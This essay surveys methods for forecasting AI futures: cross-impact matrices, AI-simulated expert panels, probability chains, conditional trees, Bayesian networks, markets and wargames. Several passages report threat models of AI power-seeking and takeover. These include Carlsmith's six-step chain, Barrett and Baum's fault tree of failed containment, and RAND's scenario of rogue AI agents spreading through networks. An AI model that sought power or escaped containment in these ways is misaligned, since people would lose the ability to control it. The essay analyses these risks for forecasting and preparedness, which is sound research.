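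Vanessa Schweizer had done an earlier version for her doctoral dissertation. She reports in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* that very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might have exceeded anything in the official set, were perfectly consistent and remained so when she changed individual scores. The case for including more high-emission futures therefore didn't depend on any one doubtful score. The official scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when she gave global environmental policy a stronger influence on the energy system, so their consistency depended on a judgement about how well policy works.

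Schweizer adds that her study anticipated the observation that real emissions were tracking the highest rates in the official scenarios. This is too generous, because the papers she cites for that observation appeared between 2006 and 2008, and she completed her doctorate in 2010. The agreement with real emissions is encouraging, but it isn't a successful forecast. The method showed that the official scenarios, which were supposed to cover the range of futures, underrepresented carbon-intensive ones. It was not designed to estimate how likely those futures were, but the gap matters to people who use that range to plan sea walls or harvests.

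Commenting on the paper in *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. Researchers who tried it there surveyed 25 experts to choose 13 social and economic factors, then used scores from 19 expert interviews to screen about 1.5 million combinations.

### AI models as the expert panel

Such interviews take a lot of time, which is the main reason studies rarely cover more than 20 developments. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) instead used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050, with specialities such as policy, technology and public behaviour. The simulated panel chose 15 factors, defined three states for each and filled in the matrix.

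The simulated experts had instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they eventually had to agree on one score for each influence and give a reason for it. The transcripts from all the workshops total more than 250,000 words. A critic can look up why the panel chose a particular score, which few human workshops make possible.

The panel also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then simulated 10,000 paths to 2050, varying the scores at random each time. The standard deviation was 0.2 for scores with the highest confidence and 1.5 for those with the lowest. A future that depends on a single doubtful score will then appear in only some of the runs, which is a useful sign that it is uncertain.

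A second panel, in which the model played ten interest groups such as industry and labour unions, picked one path to net-zero emissions for further study. That choice is not evidence about Germany, because the panel was instructed to prefer such paths.

The larger weakness is that one model played all the experts. Its five characters share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people, who may bring different knowledge to the argument. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which would help somewhat. They don't compare the matrix with one from human experts, so nobody knows how many of its scores a human panel would reject.

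The nearest comparison, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), concerns another kind of judgement. It gave panels of AI models the questions that two human panels had answered about the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human panels by an average of 5 percentage points, less than the two human panels differed from each other. On one task, however, the models estimated 51 to 61 per cent, and the humans 30 to 39 per cent. The human experts had noticed that the time people took to solve this task exaggerated its technical difficulty. The models also followed the human estimates less closely when the question asked for a count, such as the number of attackers, instead of a probability.

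These results suggest that AI panels are good enough for a first draft of a matrix. They don't show that the panels are accurate, because the human estimates could be wrong too. A model could sensibly propose all 1,890 scores, a program could then find the ones that determine which combinations survive, and human experts could debate those.

### Temporary shocks

When a matrix has more than one stable combination, a short event can have a permanent effect. Suppose the world in the worked example has fast progress, loose rules and low trust when a scandal forces parliament to pass tight rules. If progress responds first, it slows, trust then rises, and the slow progress helps keep the rules tight. The world stays in this new combination after people forget the scandal. If parliament repeals the rules before progress slows, the world returns to its original combination. A temporary rise in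 trust also has no lasting effect, because fast progress and loose rules push trust down again.

Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, looked at such disturbances using the German energy matrix. He ran four kinds of simulation, 500 times each:

- one with an unusually strong shock to the scores in 2030
- one with three different versions of the matrix, standing for different storylines
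- one that treated the scores themselves as uncertain
- one with ordinary random disturbances only

The reported results for the 2030 shock don't show a lasting switch to high emissions, although the title suggests that a passing shock can lead somewhere unexpected. This is probably because the matrix has one dominant stable combination of net-zero emissions, a strong electricity grid and high investment, so a path disturbed by a shock has few other combinations to settle into. Ross had to limit the updating to seven changes in each five-year period because most periods would otherwise have ended in that combination. With this limit, 43 per cent of the periods in the shock runs ended in an inconsistent state.

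The surprising endings came from the runs with uncertain scores, where 14 of the 500 paths (2.8 per cent) finished with high emissions. This share depends heavily on how much the uncertainty is assumed to grow. Ross increased it every period until it reached six times its starting size in 2050, while the simulated panel in the earlier paper had settled on an increase of only 50 per cent. If the confidence ratings mean the same in both papers, the standard deviation by 2050 would be 1.2 for the most trusted scores and 9 for the least trusted, on a scale only 6 points wide. Ross warns that the 2.8 per cent is a frequency within the simulation, not a probability.

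The invented example shows the mechanism more clearly than the German study does, but it can't show that the mechanism is common. To find out how common it is, someone would have to take several matrices from real experts, count how many have two or more stable combinations, and test which shocks move the system between them.

### Opinions, pairs and stability

All the scores are opinions, and changing one can change which futures the method accepts. In the worked example, low trust weakly promotes tight regulation, with scores of +1 and −1. If the experts had chosen +3 and −3, low trust would have forced tight regulation, ruling out the fast, loose and low-trust future. If they had also tripled the opposite influence of high trust, none of the eight combinations would have survived. According to Ross, Salo and colleagues objected in 2022 that consistency rules of this kind may admit very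 few scenarios or none, and don't guarantee cautious estimates of risk.

Kemp-Benedict also warned that the method's formal look can hide the worldviews of the people who fill in the table. Weimer-Jehle accepts the point, and *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) lists among the method's limitations that it studies "mental models of reality" and not reality. The usual reply is that written scenarios depend on opinions too, and a matrix at least puts them where others can change them. I find this a convincing reason to prefer a matrix to a written scenario, but it gives no reason to trust any particular matrix. Where experts disagree, the analyst can run each group's matrix separately and keep the combinations that appear in all the results, instead of averaging the groups' judgements.

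A more technical problem is that each score for the influence of one state on another stays the same regardless of the other developments. The rule about the highest sum allows some interaction, because two weak influences together can change a development that neither could change alone. But a score has the same sign in every scenario, so no single score can describe the example at the start of this report, where AI agents raised the concentration of income when there were no cheap open-weight models and lowered it when there were.

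There are two ways round this. Ross and Ross added a rule for one three-way effect: when public acceptance is high and permits come quickly, the influence of fast permits on building a strong grid rises by one point. An analyst could also merge agents and open-weight models into one development with four states, one for each cell of the original table, and score each state's influence on concentration separately. Neither solution will reveal a three-way effect, such as a sign reversal, that the experts didn't already suspect.

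Stability is also weak evidence of likelihood. With one change at a time, four of the eight starting points in the worked example lead to each surviving combination, but this doesn't give either a 50 per cent chance, since the real world starts from only one of those points. A stable combination may also take decades to arrive. Schweizer found that some of the official climate scenarios described unstable periods of transition instead of lasting trends. That may be a reason to drop them from a study of the year 2100, but for AI in 2030 the transition could be the whole period of interest. The combination of fast progress, tight regulation and high trust fails the test in the example, but a government could still face it for five difficult years.

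Ross cites Richard Rosen's 2025 article *Problems with creating useful scientifically valid futures scenarios* to support the broader criticism that a single central path or a single range of outcomes often isn't enough to guide policy. A range doesn't show whether the outcomes differ because of a shock, a different storyline or uncertainty about the influences. Ross's four kinds of simulation address this by each including a different set of causes, but they only partly succeed. The three storyline versions, for example, differ in both their scores and the size of their shocks, so a reader can't tell which caused the difference in outcomes. Ross describes the time-stepping version of the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and considers it inadmissible to present its results as a quantitative analysis of how a real system adjusts.

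### Has anyone applied it to AI?

None of the cross-impact studies described here is about the future of AI. Ross and Ross use AI to fill in a matrix about energy. The four showcase applications in Weimer-Jehle's book cover the Iran nuclear deal, energy and society, public health and the climate storylines. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of interacting global crises. These are only a few prominent examples, so a study of AI's future may still exist. The obvious place to check is the bibliography of applications that the method's developers maintain, which ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* describes.

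The existing AI tables are small enough for the method. The 46 states in the survey by Kilian and colleagues would need 1,962 scores, barely more than the German energy matrix contains. Those scores would also record the dependence between states, which the survey's averages do not show.

The 2026 British scenarios would be even easier to test, because their matrix needs only 750 scores. Experts could then check how consistent the five official scenarios are and which consistent futures they leave out, as Schweizer and Kriegler did for climate scenarios. One combination worth testing is extremely capable AI that almost anyone can use, which the British team dropped when it revised its 2023 scenarios. If that combination remained consistent in most reasonable versions of the matrix, officials would have a good reason to restore it.

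## How are probabilities put on the branches?

Cross-impact scores show which combinations contain developments that support each other, but not how likely any combination is. To calculate that, an analyst needs *conditional probabilities*, the chances of one event if another has happened. The probability of a path through a tree is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it.

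Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that thieves copy a dangerous AI model by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance that defenders are unprepared for an attack that uses it. The two are linked. The chance that defenders are unprepared is 80 per cent if the theft happens and 30 per cent if it doesn't. The table compares the correct path probabilities with those an analyst would get by ignoring the link. All the numbers are made up.

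| Path | Correct probability | Ignoring the link | Chance of a major attack on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, defenders unprepared | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 50% |
| Theft, defenders prepared | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 5% |
| No theft, defenders unprepared | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 5% |
| No theft, defenders prepared | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 0% |

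Multiplying each path's probability by its chance of an attack and adding the results gives a 17.3 per cent chance of a major attack. The analyst who ignores the link gets 12.5 per cent, mostly by greatly underestimating the probability of the worst path.

The link could exist even if theft has no effect on the defenders, because fast AI progress might cause both problems. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the chance of theft is 70 per cent and the chance that defenders are unprepared is 90 per cent. With slow progress, both chances are 10 per cent. These figures reproduce the correct column above exactly. News of a theft raises the probability of fast progress from 50 to 87.5 per cent, which raises the chance that defenders are unprepared to 80 per cent.

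A shared cause of this kind makes it more likely that both problems occur, but less likely that at least one does. In the example, the chance of at least one problem is 58 per cent, but an analyst who ignored the link would put it at 70 per cent. Much of the dispute about long chains of probabilities is about these two effects.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

The best-known chain in the debate about AI risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as hacking or strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help those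 plans.

| Condition, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
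| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he put in low and high values for the conditions, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022, a year after he first released the report, he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

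### The multiple stage fallacy

Critics think this kind of calculation produces answers that are too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and so at most about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination.

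A shared cause can explain the difference. Suppose that Trump was either a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10 per cent chance, and that the two were equally likely. At the start, his chance of passing any given stage is 50 per cent. But his chance of passing all six is about 27 per cent, not the 1.6 per cent found by multiplying six 50 per cent chances, because a strong candidate has a 53 per cent chance of passing them all. After four successes he is almost certainly a strong candidate, with an 81 per cent chance of passing the last two.

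Silver certainly knew that later probabilities should be conditional on earlier ones. But according to Arbital, people who only imagine a surprising success change their minds much less than people who see it happen. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Still, the Trump forecast is weak evidence that the method fails in general. It is a single case, which critics picked because it went wrong, and Arbital grants that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015.

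Nate Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* If an author tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages, the final probability tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two. Carlsmith had offered a three-stage version as a check, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also multiply to about 5 per cent. This is a weak check because he chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version.

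Soares's own numbers came to 77 per cent for the three-stage chain and about 69 per cent for the six-stage chain. Adding stages lowered his answer by only 8 points, so the number of stages can't explain most of the gap between 5 and 77 per cent. The two men disagree mainly about two conditions in the six-stage chain. Soares gave 90 per cent to the third, about the difficulty of building safe systems, and 95 per cent to the fifth, about whether the damage grows until humanity loses power. Carlsmith gave 40 per cent to each. On a logarithmic scale, these two conditions account for about two thirds of the gap. This seems to me the best argument for writing out the stages, since two people who state only a total can't see where they disagree.

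More seriously, the answer depends on which outcome the analyst breaks into a chain of conditions. Carlsmith lists what must happen for a catastrophe, so survival needs only one of his conditions to fail. Soares instead lists three things that humanity might need to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who work on it seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which makes the chance of survival 22.5 per cent and of catastrophe 77.5 per cent. An analyst should build both chains and, if their answers conflict, look for the conditional probabilities that are wrong.

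Carlsmith replied that some events do require many things to happen, such as somebody being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. He thinks a good argument includes shared causes as separate conditions. He also conceded that in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, AI may be able to do far worse, so he was considering a higher probability for the fifth condition.

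### Missing routes and missing steps

The other complaint about chains is that they leave out alternative routes. Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* argues that pessimists often show that one design will fail and conclude that nobody will reach the goal, even though a technology fails only if every route to it fails. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of making bomb material in parallel, each with formidable obstacles, and needed only one to work.

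If five independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. But the routes may all need the same scarce resource, such as computing power. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of having enough of it, and each route has an 80 per cent chance of success if there is enough and no chance otherwise. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 25 per cent. Branwen accepts that chains are valid where a law of physics rules out every route or where a process has a single bottleneck.

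Whether the missing routes matter depends on the case. Branwen and the programmer Jeff Kaufman disagree about how much they matter for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Branwen thinks a chain of 10 per cent chances is invalid for cryonics because each step has alternatives. For example, the company storing the bodies could go bankrupt without the bodies thawing. Kaufman defends his own chain for cryonics in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and looked for other routes, but he gave the main one he found, repairing the frozen body itself, less than a 0.1 per cent chance.

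Kaufman adds that businesses successfully use chains to predict how many website visitors will become customers. This shows that the arithmetic works when the numbers are good. But a business can count how many of its thousands of visitors completed each step, and nobody has such counts for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

Carlsmith agrees that his 5 per cent is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six conditions don't hold. For example, somebody without a strong incentive to build a dangerous system might build one out of scientific curiosity. He would add only a percentage point or two for such routes, since he thinks nearly every story of catastrophe includes most of his conditions. If he is right, these routes matter much less than the links between the conditions.

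Omissions can also make an estimate too high. Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. If an author gives an 80 per cent chance to "a company builds the system and uses it widely" and forgets that the company also needs enough electricity, the estimate is too high unless the electricity is certain. Adding up routes can also inflate an estimate, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Suppose there are ten routes to a catastrophe, no two of which can happen together, and the true chance of each is 2 per cent. A writer who gives each one 5 per cent, which hardly looks excessive, will report a total of 50 per cent instead of 20.

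Long chains remain in use for questions about AI's future. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply the probabilities of conditional steps, including ones on hardware and politics, to get a 0.4 per cent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They defend this figure partly by saying that an answer above 10 per cent would need probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". This is a poor defence against this criticism, because the correct probability for each of the last two stages in the Trump example was about 90 per cent, which would also have felt unreasonably high in August 2015.

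### Which questions are worth asking

Even a careful analyst can estimate only a few conditional probabilities, so the choice of events in the tree matters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for choosing them that the Forecasting Research Institute tested. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. The outcome of interest was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000.

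In an interview of about an hour, each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would change this estimate a lot and had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening. Interviewees usually named events for three successive dates. The result was a *conditional tree*, a small tree of events with an updated chance of extinction on each branch. The researchers then turned the events into 75 precisely worded questions. One was whether AI systems will, by 2030, shut many people in some country out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life.

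They compared the questions by their *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. If U is the final outcome and c is the event in the question, then

VOI = P(c) · D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) · D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability, p, is from another, q:

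D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A question whose answer revealed the outcome itself would have the highest possible value, −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)). The researchers report each question's score as a percentage of this maximum.

One superforecaster's answers to the question about exclusion from ordinary life show how the formula works. The forecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and the chance of the event at 0.5 per cent, but would raise the chance of extinction to 10 per cent if the event happened. If it didn't happen, the chance of extinction would have to be about 0.05 per cent. The formula gives 0.00198 out of a maximum of 0.00791, a score of 25 per cent. An event with an even chance of happening, which would move the same forecaster to either 0.15 or 0.05 per cent, would score only 1.7 per cent. For people who think extinction is very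 unlikely, the measure can therefore give a higher score to a rare event that would change their forecast a lot than to one that is likely to change it a little.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these and other ratings to pick a smaller set, and the same superforecasters then spent longer on 13 of the new questions. Seven or eight of them also rated ten popular questions about AI from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

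The comparison doesn't show that a typical interview question is nine times better, because most of the 13 had done well in the first round, while the popular questions had only attracted many users. The single 25 per cent score also raised the averages. Without it, the exclusion question's average would fall from 3.6 to about 0.5 per cent, and the average for all the new 2030 questions would fall by about a third, though it would still be well above that of the popular ones. Questions written to be informative should beat questions that people enjoy answering, but the result suggests that forecasting websites could easily do better.

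McCaslin and colleagues also had seven superforecasters consider four of the highest-scoring events together and give probabilities for all 16 combinations of the events happening or not happening. The events were the exclusion of many people from ordinary life, cheap pathogens that could cause extinction, an AI disaster with more than a million deaths and no effective response, and an AI that developers had to shut down for seeking power. If all four happened, the average chance of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before. If none happened, it would fall to 0.3 times its previous level.

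The separate answers could not have produced these figures. In the earlier survey, the four events raised the forecasters' estimates by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying these gives a factor of about 1,400, which would turn the group's average estimate of 0.25 per cent into more than 350 per cent. Part of the gap comes from averaging, since a forecaster with a tiny starting estimate can have an enormous factor. The two surveys therefore don't cleanly measure how the events interact, but they do show why researchers have to ask forecasters about the combination directly.

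The forecasters' estimates were also unstable. Between the two surveys, one of the seven moved from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and another from 1 to 4.2 per cent. The changes may have come from events in the intervening months or from thinking through the combinations. Either way, they were larger than the changes that many of the events in the study would have caused.

A separate group of 11 experts, who thought extinction much more likely than the superforecasters did, rated some of the same questions. On one question, the two groups would update in opposite directions. If no AI system in 2070 is both highly capable and aligned, the experts would on average raise their estimates of extinction by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The researchers suggest that the directions differ because the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that no highly capable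 AI exists at all.

Very few people took part, and the researchers warn against relying on the rankings. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews, 75 questions to write and many difficult forecasts. The experts were less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. More fundamentally, value of information measures how much people *expect* to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. Nobody can begin to check that until the first answers arrive in 2030, and few experiments have tested whether people can make accurate conditional forecasts.

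Molly (2025) says in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* that inconsistent answers can be useful. In her example, a forecaster first gives an outcome a 10 per cent chance, then estimates the chance of a related event and the chance of the outcome with and without it. The later estimates imply a 13 per cent chance of the outcome. Molly treats the difference as a sign that the related event made the forecaster think, instead of forcing the numbers to agree. She and Rajashree Agrawal also tried to reduce the labour by training GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write questions. At a small session in 2023, people who didn't know which questions came from the model rated its questions more informative on average than those written by the humans in the room.

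### Networks that share causes

A *Bayesian network* represents a shared cause once, whereas an analyst using an ordinary tree has to repeat it on every branch it affects. Each event is a point in the network's diagram, with arrows to it from the events its probability directly depends on. In the theft example, arrows run from the speed of progress to theft and to the defenders' readiness. If the speed of progress affected ten yes-or-no events that were otherwise independent, the network would need 21 probabilities, while a full table of the 2,048 combinations would need 2,047.

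Engineers often begin with a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a disaster to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Their catastrophe needs six conditions:

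- Such self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start it.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum gave none of these a probability because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. Anyone who adds probabilities must decide how the conditions are linked. A developer in a hurry might neglect both containment and safe goals, and multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would then make a catastrophe look too unlikely. The model also includes decisions that could change the risk, such as setting up review boards for dangerous research. Another is improving human abilities so that people keep up with AI, which could reduce some risks but increase others, since more capable humans might also build an unsafe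 AI.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which David Manheim and others described in a 2022 report, drew a larger network of the whole debate. Its points include disputed claims, such as that AI progress will be sudden, and its arrows show which other claims depend on them. A reader who changes one belief can trace its effects on several arguments. Soares wanted that kind of link between stages, which Carlsmith's list lacks. But the project mainly produced a map of the disagreements, and without well-founded probabilities the map can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

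Recent work has put numbers on narrower risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks to estimate annual losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks, both with the best current AI and with an AI that gets top scores on the relevant tests. The networks can estimate the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but because of a simplification, they can't be used to calculate how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. An analyst would often need that calculation to work out which step defenders should block. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks for deciding how much risk is too much, because new evidence about one event automatically changes the estimates for the others.

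Networks quickly become hard to fill in as they grow. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that current methods can't handle the number of interacting variables in AI risk. They note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although there is no agreement on what that is. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) consider Bayesian networks promising for risks whose causes overlap, but list them as future work. They regard failures shared by several AI systems as the most important gap.

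A network can also help an analyst avoid mistaking a sign of danger for a cause of it. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and governments are much more likely to limit computing power if AI is dangerous.

| | Chance of a limit | Catastrophe without a limit | Catastrophe with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| AI is fairly safe | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

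The limit halves the risk in both rows, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 8.9 per cent given a limit and 4.5 per cent given no limit, because governments mostly adopt limits when AI is dangerous. A forecaster could therefore be right to worry more on hearing of a limit, but an official who took this as advice against limits would reject a policy that works. Jackson and colleagues credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the mathematics for separating what a limit indicates from what it causes. The conditional trees study did not require its links to be causal, so its results suggest which developments to watch for but can't be used to decide which actions to take.

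### Betting on combinations

The economist Robin Hanson proposed getting these probabilities from a market. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and its price serves as a probability. If the contract for a serious AI accident trades at 40 cents and the one for an international limit on computing power trades at 50 cents, the probability of a limit after an accident could still be anything from 0 to 100%. A *combinatorial market* lets people bet on that probability directly, or on any other combination of the events it covers.

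Few people would want to take the other side of such a specific bet, so Hanson designed an automatic trader that always offers a price. Suppose the current probability of a limit, given an accident, is 60 per cent, and a trader who thinks it should be 90 per cent raises it to that. If an accident happens and a limit follows, she receives b · ln(0.9/0.6), where b sets the size of the stakes. If an accident happens without a limit, she pays b · ln(0.4/0.1). If there is no accident, the bet is cancelled. With b at $100, she would win about $41 or lose about $139. On average, she profits if 90 per cent is right and loses money if 60 per cent was right, so she has a reason to state her honest opinion.

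The automatic trader must keep all its prices consistent with one another, which is hard. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, and one bet can change the probabilities of all of them. Computer scientists have shown that calculating exact prices is intractable in general. SciCast, a market on science and technology that Hanson and others ran in the mid-2010s, made the calculation manageable by storing the probabilities in a Bayesian network. This works while each event has few links to others. But people cannot bet on a link that the network leaves out, which may be one that only they have noticed.

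A market is also poorly suited to estimating the chance of human extinction, the outcome in the conditional trees study, because nobody could collect winnings afterward. Traders could still bet on earlier events in such a tree, such as whether a large AI accident by 2030 would make an international limit more likely, and collect their money within a few years.

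## Can players or software find branches that an analyst misses?

Trees, tables and networks can combine only the developments that an analyst has listed. People acting out a crisis can add new ones, because each of them wants something different and looks for a way to get it. A search program can't add developments, but it can try far more orders and combinations of the listed ones than a person has time for. Language models can stand in for players or authors, which makes extra games and stories easier to produce but not necessarily more varied.

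### Players with opposed aims

An author who writes every part tends to have each character do what the story needs. In a story about a treaty between the United States and China that limits computing power, the author will probably have both countries keep the treaty or have one of them cheat. In a game about the same treaty, the person playing an American company might move its data centres to a country that never signed. That country's player might demand a share of the profits, and the Chinese player might then accuse the Americans of cheating. The treaty could then collapse even though both governments had kept it. Nobody had to think of the whole sequence, because each player only looked for a good next move.

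Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, compared this approach with other ways of imagining AI's future. Novelists and film-makers have to entertain, so they tend to depict extremes and AI with a robot body. Specialists argue more carefully but often have a partial view and overlook feedback between fields. Video games let people try alternatives, but only those that the developers had the money and skill to build. In a scenario-planning workshop, participants explore the future as one team, while a wargame puts them in opposing roles. Avin concluded that realistic role-playing exercises were getting too little attention.

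That conclusion led Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues to develop *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about an AI race. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators oversaw 43 games over about four years and saw several patterns recur. Races made the situation less stable, players negotiated international agreements that later came under strain, cybersecurity strongly influenced the race, and unexpected crises changed its course.

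Recurring patterns are useful for teaching, but they are the results least likely to be new. Anyone who thinks briefly about an AI race will think of a broken agreement. A branch that an analyst missed is more likely to have appeared in only one or two of the 43 games, so a summary of common patterns leaves it out. The patterns may also come from the rules. If a game makes it easy to steal a model, players will steal models in most runs, whatever real companies would do.

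The AI Futures Project took ideas for *AI 2027* from about 25 of its own exercises, but readers can't tell from the two endings how many exercises went the same way. If 20 had ended with AI in control and five with a treaty, that count would be useful alongside the story, as would any ending that only one group reached.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, where Kahn worked out his alternative paths to nuclear war, now runs exercises about crises involving AGI. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants. Each run lasts two hours, so the average run has about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total of "hundreds" of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario presents an urgent national crisis and a signpost on the way to a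 world transformed by AI.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players play senior officials advising the American president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. On the first turn, the players learn that the country is under a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. On the second, about a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and damaging economies and armed forces, and nobody knows why.

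The players' advice depended heavily on who they thought had attacked. They favoured incompatible responses to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI. A one-step analysis of "a massive AI cyberattack" would miss this, because the same attack leads to different futures depending on what officials believe about it. A threat of retaliation might deter China, for example, but it would have no effect on an AI and could deprive the United States of the Chinese help it needed to shut the AI down.

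Players also noticed practical obstacles. Most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, and the government would need the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted faster ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and switching off compromised machines, all ready before the crisis.

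But nobody in these runs plays China, an AI company or the AI. All the players advise one government, so they disagree as colleagues, but no opponent gains when they make a mistake. The designers also wrote both turns in advance, so a group that recommends a strike on China in the first turn doesn't face a Chinese player's response in the second. Even the courses of action come from the players' fictional staffs, although the discussion can go beyond them.

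This design suits RAND's purpose, which Girven describes as preparedness rather than prediction. Smith and colleagues wanted an exercise that busy people could join without preparation, so they could repeat it with many groups. It works well for discovering that officials have no plan for a rogue AI, but is less suited to finding out how a crisis would develop once several sides start responding to each other.

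### How much a few games can reveal

The number of runs limits what any exercise can find. If a share *p* of all possible groups would make a certain move, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the move never appears, *p* could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 per cent confidence.

| Exercise | Runs | Chance of seeing a move that 10% of groups would make | Highest plausible share for a move that never appeared |
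|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 4 | 34% | 53% |
| RAND's Viral Uplift | 10 | 65% | 26% |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 99% | 7% |

The ten runs in the middle row come from *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In them, 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Four runs are enough to collect good suggestions, but a move that half of all groups would make could plausibly come up in none of the four.

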